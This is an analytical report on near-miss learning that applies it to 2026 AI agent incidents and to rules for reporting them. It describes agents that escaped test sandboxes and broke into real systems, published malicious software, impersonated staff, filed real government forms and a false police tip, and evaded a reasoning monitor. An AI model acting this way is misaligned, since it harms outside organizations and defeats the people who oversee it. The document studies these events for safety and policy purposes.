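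Many near misses are never reported. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses, of whom only 33% correctly recognized a near miss. Another 42% took it for a hazard, 17% for an adverse event (one that harmed a patient), and 8% for a sentinel event, the most serious category. About half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system. The wrong answers partly reflect confusion about terms, and a nurse who calls a near miss a hazard may still take it seriously. People might report more near misses if the form had one box for "anything that worried you" instead of asking them to choose the right term.

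Fear seems to discourage staff most from reporting the near misses that a hospital most needs to know about. Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs vulnerability* (2021) summarizes research by Jung and colleagues on radiation treatment for cancer. They studied psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes or ask awkward questions without suffering for it. This belief made more difference to reporting the closer a near miss had come to harming a patient. A team that feels unsafe may therefore report plenty of trivial events but few serious ones, and its manager could mistake this for a good safety record.

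Researchers agree less about whether near-miss reporting prevents accidents. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which companies that analyzed near misses and acted on them had fewer serious accidents afterwards. In *The use of workers’ near-miss reports to improve organizational management*, however, Demich, Haas and McGuire write that most companies require near-miss reports but that it is unclear how the reports affect what companies do next. Their study followed one producer of sand, gravel and similar materials for a single quarter, which is too short to detect a change in serious accidents.

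Companies that investigate near misses carefully probably also maintain their machines and train their staff, so comparing companies can make reporting look responsible for safety gains that came from these other habits. A better test would introduce the same reporting system at different sites in random order and compare injuries at sites that have it with injuries at sites still waiting for it. Researchers would need a great many sites, though counting minor injuries as well as deaths would reduce the number.

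### One major injury, 29 minor ones and 300 escapes

Safety managers have long justified near-miss reporting with a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1929. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many people took this to mean that reducing the number of no-injury accidents would reduce the number of major injuries in proportion.

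The paper on workers' turnover intentions misquotes Heinrich's figures, stating that there are 300 near misses behind each *minor* accident, which would make 29 × 300 = 8,700 for each major one. In 1993, researchers for Britain's Health and Safety Executive counted seven minor injuries and 189 events without injury for each injury that kept somebody off work for more than three days. Their ratio differs from Heinrich's, but the two results do not strictly conflict because they use different definitions of a serious injury. The ratio is not a law of accidents, since it changes with the definitions and with people's willingness to report.

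A larger problem is that hazards differ in their ratio of near misses to deaths. In a hypothetical factory, people slip 1,000 times a year without getting hurt, and gas leaks 20 times a year without igniting. One person dies for every 10,000 harmless slips, and one for every 50 leaks that don't ignite.

| | Near misses a year | Expected deaths a year | Near misses per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,020 | 0.50 | 2,040 |
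| After halving the slips | 520 | 0.45 | about 1,160 |
| After stopping the gas leaks | 1,000 | 0.10 | 10,000 |

Better floors would cut near misses almost in half but expected deaths by only a tenth. Stopping the leaks would hardly change the number of near misses but would prevent four in five deaths. Heinrich's ratio gives no reason to prefer stopping the leaks. The precursor analysis that nuclear engineers use would rank the leaks first, because it weights each event by its chance of becoming a disaster.

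A more modest version of Heinrich's idea is still reasonable. When a near miss and an accident have the same cause, the near misses usually happen more often, so an organization that investigates them gets more chances to find the cause before anybody is hurt. This is a good reason to collect reports, but not to set a target for how many there are. A manager whose bonus depended on a lower number would start with common, minor hazards such as slippery floors, or might make reporting unpleasant.

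## How have AI incidents without serious harm been interpreted?

AI developers test their models as agents, giving them tasks to carry out on a computer, often for hours and with little supervision. During 2026 several developers admitted that agents had acted on real computers and websites they were supposed to leave alone. The known damage was small, mostly exposed data and bogus forms.

Whether these incidents were near misses depends on which harm is meant, as it did at the Montara oil well. An agent that gets into a company's database has caused a breach, but the same event is a near miss for any worse harm the agent could have done there.

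### What kept the harm small?

On July 21 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left one open, and three models used it to enter real organizations' systems.

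Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on. No safeguard or person stopped it, and the damage was probably limited because the model was looking for one hidden text and had little use for other data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository that programmers install from. Fifteen real systems ran the software in about an hour, before the repository's security checks removed it. Those checks were a safeguard, but chance largely decided who installed the software before it was removed.

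The third model, an unreleased one, broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped. At first this looked like good behavior. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment. Researchers had restarted the model from different points in the run to see what else it might have done. In most of these reruns it kept attacking, so Anthropic now thinks the stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

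Anthropic could get a rough idea of how likely a worse outcome was by running the model again. Few investigators of near misses can do this. NASA could not launch Atlantis a hundred times to see how often the foam would hit something vital, and nuclear engineers have to estimate such odds.

In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

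Another model was inventing and carrying out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved killing. It submitted a tip saying it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached an investigator. Ordinary office procedures seem to have prevented harm in both cases, but they might not have stopped a model that completed every field or wrote a more convincing tip.

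An OpenAI agent got behind the public pages of an Australian government website about spending on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, dates this to June, while ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives July 18. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, reports OpenAI's statement that the agent reached only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records. Nobody stopped the agent, which found little of value because the portal held little. That may reflect a sensible decision to keep patient records elsewhere, or luck about which website the task led to. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that three other Australian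 government systems may also have been breached.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test by Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models. In October, the firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, where they tried to break in and posed as its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they recognized the copy and twice returned to the real site. There were no answers to steal. Supervision was weaker than it should have been because a manager was on medical leave.

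Except perhaps in the Epoch case, the organizations affected seem to have learned about the agents from the developers, often months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the organization heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three Claude break-ins | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| A fourth, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |
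| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 |
| Police tip | July 18 | Late September | Early October |
| Medicare portal | June or July | By September 10 | September 10 |

As happened near Washington's airport, nobody could learn from escapes they had not noticed, but an apparently clean record can still reassure people. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, so in early July 2026 it could have pointed to 17 months without a known break-in, even though its models had been getting out since January.

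### How developers, officials and critics described them

Anthropic interpreted the same break-ins differently in two reports six weeks apart. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests. It expressed "cautious optimism" and noted that the newest model had stopped. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and found that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

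The two descriptions call for different repairs. Closing the open connection is enough if that was the whole problem, but if the models also tend to explain away signs of harm, closing it removes an enabling condition and leaves a latent error in place.

Critics soon had another reason to doubt the July explanation. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a test. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar described the "most egregious case" as an agent that reportedly tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a setup mistake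 could not explain what it did there.

The table sorts some of the main descriptions into resilient wording (a disaster that did not happen) and vulnerable wording (one that almost did).

| Who | Incident | Words used | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Break-ins | "cautious optimism" | Resilient |
| Anthropic, September | Break-ins | "may have been a lucky outcome" | Vulnerable |
| Anthropic, October | Forms and other cases | "minimal real-world impact" | Resilient |
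| White House task force | Forms and other cases | "unauthorized and fraudulent use" | Neither: accuses the company |
| Philadelphia police | False tip | "unacceptable" | Neither: about the delay |
| Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister | Medicare portal | "way too long" | Neither: about the delay |
| Richard Marles, his deputy | Medicare portal | "not particularly sensitive" | Resilient |
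| Richard Marles | Medicare portal | "This is a warning" | Vulnerable |
| Neely | Epoch website | "Nobody was harmed" | Resilient |

Much of the official criticism fits neither type. Albanese and the Philadelphia police objected to how long the developers took to tell them. That complaint is fair, but it has little to do with how close anyone came to serious harm, and people who hear only this criticism may conclude that developers just need to notify people sooner. Marles, an exception, compared the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed without anyone asking it to. His comparison separates the small loss from the worrying behavior, as a good near-miss report should.

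The September assessment also reported that the models had stuck to their assigned task and had not tried to hide what they did, and that released models have extra safeguards. Omitting these reassuring facts would have overstated the risk. Most of the change since July came from new evidence, so the case is a poor example of a change in wording alone. It better illustrates how long a reassuring first impression can last before anyone checks it.

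### What the incidents changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its search. It also temporarily paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It added live monitors that can block an agent, wrote new tests for the behavior it had found, and set conditions for outside firms that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI quarantined the model at the center of the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. A later letter from the Office of Rep. Casar noted these steps and asked whether Anthropic would do the same.

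But 19 of the 20 visa applications date from August, after Anthropic had announced the break-ins. The lessons in the July report were mainly for cybersecurity tests. The visa model was filling in a practice form, which must have looked much less dangerous, but it too could reach the live internet. Anthropic did not turn off live internet access for all its internal tests until October. It might have done so sooner if it had drawn broader lessons from the July incidents, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

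The US government also responded more firmly to the forms than to the break-ins. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote its statement that the process "is not optional", but note that it specified no penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents and near misses during the training and testing of AI agents.

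The Australian government closed the Medicare portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It also opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach. The Epoch incident seems to have had no official consequences. Epoch and Trajectory each published an account, though no regulator required it. Epoch proposed that testing firms get consent before a test, monitor agents during it and report fully afterwards.

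### Do harmless incidents warn people or get them used to danger?

Hoefer thinks incidents like these are valuable as warnings if somebody collects them. He argues that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, but a collection shows which controls fail repeatedly and which ones catch the failures. It can also show which alarming events rarely lead to anything worse, so a good collection might make people less worried about some things. Neely goes further and credits the two accounts of the Epoch incident with doing more for testing standards in two weeks than any AI bill then before a parliament. He admits that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect.

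The events of July are good evidence for this view. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that the OpenAI incident alarmed people who work on AI policy, and that other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own search. Airlines also seem to look for problems after another airline has an accident.

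Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give reasons to think that one more warning may not change what organizations do about a danger. They argue that the conditions behind disasters such as Challenger are widespread in information technology, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news. One of their cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they discounted earlier incidents. On this view, organizations usually know about the danger before a disaster happens.

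Some people thought even the summer's pauses came too late. Fortune (2026) reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed them but hoped the next ones would come before any "absurd loss of control events". Some in the industry attributed the pauses to a letter about the pace of AI development, so the incidents may not have been the only cause.

The way people write about the incidents shows small signs of habituation. Curi and colleagues refer to companies' posts about the "latest escapades" of their models. Anthropic described the October cases as "significantly less severe" than the break-ins. That is probably true, but serious incidents also make later, moderate ones look smaller by comparison. Anthropic also wrote in September that the break-ins did not represent "categorically new failure modes", since it had already seen milder forms of the same behavior. In one test,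 for example, a Claude model had justified taking part in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical.

Shuttle managers treated familiar damage as a reason to fly, but Anthropic wrote that the break-ins had changed its view of how serious a familiar fault's consequences could be.

The evidence from the second half of 2026 favors the people who see these incidents as warnings. The official response became firmer between July and October, even though the October cases were milder. However, that may be because the models had used the US government's systems, or because the task force was new and wanted to show that it was in charge. A few months is also too short to rule out habituation, which took years at NASA. A better test would be whether an incident as serious as the July break-ins still leads a developer to stop its tests in 2028.

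### How far does the near-miss research apply?

The experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and their colleagues used hurricanes, spacecraft and oil wells, not AI incidents, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork. Commercial pressure is one reason to expect a similar effect. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, said that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that might value it at $1 trillion, while a Chinese competitor claimed to have a better model. Anthropic filed for its own listing in October. A long pause could have been as awkward for either company as a delayed launch was for NASA in 2002.

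Small incidents are also likely to be frequent. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs a security firm, expects more of them. Most will probably resemble the visa forms more than the Hugging Face break-in. A safety team that reviews a stray form every week may get used to them, much as Chinese households seem to have got used to mild freezing rain.

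Developers also write the first account of their own incidents. They answer to investors, customers and regulators, so they have a reason to judge themselves leniently, as pilots do when they answer to an employer. An outside investigator such as METR has less reason to be lenient, but it needs to see the same records.

Publicity makes people less likely to count a near miss as a success. Unlike the minor-looking events that airlines overlooked, these incidents made headlines around the world, and one led to a conversation between a prime minister and OpenAI's chief executive. Probably few people at OpenAI counted the Medicare breach as a success. Findings about overlooked near misses may apply better to the much larger number of odd AI actions that newspapers never report.

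Many of the AI incidents also came from deliberate tests. Engineers crash-test a car to find its weaknesses, so if the car is damaged, they are not reassured by the dummy's survival. Similarly, a developer that finds a model attacking a simulated company has learned about a fault without relying on luck. That defense is weaker for the break-ins, because the tests were supposed to be sealed and were not. It may not apply to the Medicare breach at all, because Albanese assumed that the agent had been doing commercial research.

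Software incidents also leave better evidence than most accidents. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity, which suggests it did not regard the matter as a success. Its researchers could also change the evidence a model saw and run it again. They found that making it more obvious that Mythos 5 was on the real internet had little effect on its behavior until the evidence was unmistakable. Reruns like these are a good remedy for outcome bias because they show a range of possible results instead of one lucky one, but they help only if somebody thinks an incident is worth rerunning.

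Researchers could test the effect directly with the model that stopped. One group would read the July description, in which the model recognizes a real target and ends its attack. A second group would also learn that the model usually continued the attack in reruns, and a third would read nothing about the incident. Everyone would then decide whether to approve the next test without extra monitoring. If the first group approved it more often than the third, that would be similar to the rover result, but for AI. The second group might be more cautious simply because it knew more, a problem the hurricane experiments also had.

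### A harmless record and a more capable successor

A year of using one model without serious harm may not show that a more capable replacement is safe, though a developer may be tempted to count it as evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar argument by Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX-8. But the version in the new aircraft had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

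An older AI model may have done no harm because it wasn't capable enough to cause any. In the invented example below, the newer model tries to break into outside systems half as often, but far more of its attempts succeed.

| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it attempts a break-in | 2% | 1% |
| Attempts that succeed | 1% | 50% |
| Expected break-ins in 1,000 runs | 0.2 | 5 |
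| Chance of no break-ins in 1,000 runs | 82% | Less than 1% |

The older model would probably complete 1,000 runs without a break-in, and its successor would break in 25 times as often. A developer that followed the reasoning behind precursor analysis and counted attempts would have found about 20 by the older model and could have investigated them before the successor arrived.

A model can also have a good record because it has rarely had the opportunity to do harm. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 test in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers many models and tasks, while the second is for a situation chosen because it had gone wrong before. But they suggest that break-ins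 were rare mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare. A successor given longer tasks and more access will encounter such circumstances more often.

Behavior also doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. In July Anthropic noted that the oldest of the three models had continued its attack while the newest had stopped. It said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but wanted more testing. Later work undermined that pattern, because the newest model usually continued when researchers reran it, and Mythos 5 behaved worse than the older Opus 4.7, which became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the re-created tests. That is an improvement on 80%, but researchers found it by testing the new models, and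 nobody could have inferred it from the older models' records.

Safeguards also need to be retested on each new model, because a monitor that works on one can fail on the next. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have caught the break-ins by Opus 4.7 and the unreleased model, but they would have missed the one by Mythos 5 because that model's reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation.

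A model's past failures are probably a better guide to its successor's behavior than a record without harm. If a developer trains the successor in much the same way, a fault in the older model is a good reason to look for it in the new one, but a lack of harm may only mean that the older model lacked the skill or opportunity to cause it. Anthropic now tests new models on re-creations of situations in which earlier ones failed. These tests would catch a repeat of the 2026 break-ins, but before the break-ins Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A more capable model may first fail in another situation that nobody has thought to test.

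## Do AI reporting rules cover incidents in which nobody was hurt?

The developers that disclosed break-ins and stray forms in 2026 mostly decided for themselves what to report and when. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has escaped its limits. Several states have reporting laws, but their threshold depends mainly on harm, and no such incident has clearly met it.

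An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A developer gives an agent a research task about water quality. The agent finds a working password online, enters a water company's control system and prepares a command that would raise the chlorine level in the supply. Before the agent can send the command, the developer's server runs out of disk space, which stops the agent. It has not changed or copied anything, or hidden anything from its developer. This is a near miss because only the full disk prevented harm.

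### What would each rule require?

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard" in 2024, but they create no duty to report anything. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The water case is a hazard, although that term is broader than "near miss" because it also covers a dangerous flaw that nobody has triggered yet.

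The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. Under the definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident qualifies only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

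On that wording, the developer in the water case does not have to report the break-in, because it led to nothing. But the Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered that break-in but may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not cover even that one. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

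Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Entering a water company's control system probably counts as a serious breach, so a developer that signed the code should report it within five days. The code also mentions near misses, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* indicates that developers supply data on them only as part of a report on a serious incident. A developer that has had only near misses would therefore have no report in which to include them.

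California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
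- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The water case fits none of these. A harmless event can qualify under the item on deception, but the water agent deceived nobody. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required reports of certain incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm, whether or not the harm followed. Governor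 Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition as SB 53, but its usual reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the act's starting date as January 1, 2027. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

The federal government's approach is broader but less binding. The White House task force demanded immediate disclosure in October, then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process, as Hoefer describes. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). This voluntary guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent seriously oversteps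 its operator's limits without being told to, even if nobody outside is affected. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The water case is a full control incident because the agent had already gone beyond its task. It would have been a control near-miss if the disk had filled up after the agent found the password but before it logged in. The federal terms are based on how close an agent came to escaping control, while "near miss" in the report usually refers to how close people came to harm.

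| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? | Covers the water case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD terms | Harm, or a plausible route to it | None | None | Voluntary terms | Yes, as a hazard |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Yes, for signatories | Probably |
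| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Yes, but with no stated penalties | Yes |
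| Federal key practices | Loss of control, or a near-miss | No binding deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, as a control incident |

The state laws with firm deadlines do not cover incidents in which nobody was hurt. The federal requests that clearly cover such incidents have no stated penalties. The federal arrangements were also unfinished in early November, when NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information as future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.

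### How a harm-based trigger creates outcome bias

Suppose the developer's server had had a little more disk space, so that the agent sent its command, the chlorine level rose and several people fell ill. In both versions, the developer made the mistakes of giving the agent open internet access and leaving it unmonitored, but California requires a report only when people fall ill.

Under a harm-based trigger, whether regulators hear about a mistake therefore depends on its outcome. They may judge the reports they read fairly and still get a biased picture, because the near misses never reach them.

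Such a record also varies a lot by chance. Suppose agents in one state seriously exceed their limits 200 times a year, and each event has a 1% chance of injuring someone. A register of injuries would receive two entries in an average year, but in about one year in seven it would receive none. If developers halved the number of events to 100, there would still be about a one in four chance of two or more injuries the next year. A regulator who saw only the register could easily miss a large improvement, or be falsely reassured by a year with no entries.

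According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing annual anonymized reports of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. If none of the 2026 break-ins met the threshold, the state's report for that year could omit them all.

That would be an odd result for SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes as a way to learn more about AI's risks before lawmakers write stricter rules. The state could still get some information about near misses from risk assessments. According to the California Legislature, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But these assessments need not describe any particular event.

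### Reasons to wait for harm

A near-miss rule could produce too many reports to review carefully. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a month and one in 1,000 involves something that might count as a near miss, it would file 1,000 reports a month. At three hours per report, reviewing that one developer's reports would take about 19 people working full time. Most of the reports would concern trivial events, and the few important ones might get less attention than they would on their own.

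The strength of this objection depends on what triggers a report. A rule that covered only unauthorized entry into outside systems would have applied to six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search. It would cover the water case without requiring anyone to estimate how close the agent came to poisoning people. But it would miss some dangerous events, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring without leaving the developer's network.

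Lawmakers may also prefer harm because it seems easier to identify. A death is usually clear, while engineers can argue for weeks about whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable". A company that faces fines for late reports can fairly ask for a threshold it can recognize in time. But much of the EU's harm-based definition is vague too. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are undefined or only loosely described, and that industry has criticized them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) says the Commission drafted guidance on a related duty for high-risk AI systems, partly to explain which disruptions are "serious" or "irreversible". Although a harm-based trigger makes the worst cases easy to classify, the disagreement over Hugging Face suggests that it does not settle hard ones.

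The concern about candor is harder to answer. A useful report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. If developers had to report every near miss, some might describe events less frankly or search their records less thoroughly. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs has less to report. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

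Existing rules offer some protection to those who report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with other parts of government. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Both protections are weaker than American aviation's promise not to punish people who report hazards.

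GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, proposes making near-miss reporting mandatory and testing "safe harbors", which would protect developers that report early and frankly. The proposals would also extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, specify what data developers must keep, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses. Developers need to keep data because they cannot investigate a run whose records they have deleted. A safe harbor that is too generous could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting first.

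Others would require reports of only the worst events. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, and voluntary for near misses. This would limit the number of reports and ease companies' fears about reporting. However, developers would still choose which near misses to disclose, as they did for most of 2026.

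### What a log of near misses would add

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and describes how incident reports can reveal new risks, help test whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate what to charge. Knowing how often a failure leads to harm helps with all three.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide expected loss into three parts:

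E[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

Here *P*(*F*) is the chance of a failure, *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation *A*, and E[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of that harm. The middle term is similar to *q*, the chance that an overflowing tank starts a fire. A register of injuries contains only the failures that did harm, so it isn't enough on its own to estimate this term. A complete log of 200 failures, two of them harmful, would give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

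Real logs would be incomplete. If developers reported both harmful failures but only a quarter of the 198 harmless ones, the log would contain about 52 events, and the estimated share of failures that cause harm would rise from 1% to almost 4%. A regulator would need to check some developers' raw records to find out how much was missing. The estimate would also apply only to agents with similar supervision. A developer that let its agents work for days instead of hours, with fewer checks, could not assume that the 1% estimate still held.

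Srivastava and Sah suggest that developers can measure the middle term from the design of their controls, such as how quickly someone can stop a system. This assumes that a harmful output always does harm once the system carries it out. The 2026 break-ins do not fit that assumption well, because agents entered real systems and still did little damage. A log of why each event ended harmlessly would be more useful here, because it could separate failures that a monitor stopped from those that ended because a disk happened to be full.

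### What public databases miss

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of "harms or near harms", but its recent entries mostly involve actual harm. In September 2026, two of the five entries on its front page concerned police officers who had used license-plate readers to track women. The others concerned an AI note-taker that added false drug use to a patient's medical record, sexual images that a man made of women without their consent, and a knife attack on three young boys, which the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. The reports came from news outlets and a prosecutor's office.

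Five entries are a small sample, but the pattern is to be expected in a collection that relies on public reports. Journalists write about victims' complaints and about arrests, but in the water case the only evidence might be a log on the developer's server. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also draws on news reports, so it is likely to miss the same events.

The mix of behavior in the databases also differs from what the federal definition of a control incident covers. In four of the five entries, a person used a tool to do something harmful. Only the note-taker seems to have done something nobody asked it to do. The databases can therefore show what kinds of harm are reaching the public, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents exceed their instructions.

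Reports from developers would fill only part of this gap. Matias and Zhang point out that the makers of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, often cannot see what happens to the models. They want the other companies that build and run AI products to report too. If somebody ran the water agent on a downloaded model, the model's maker would have no log to search, and the only record of the escape might be on the computer with the full disk.
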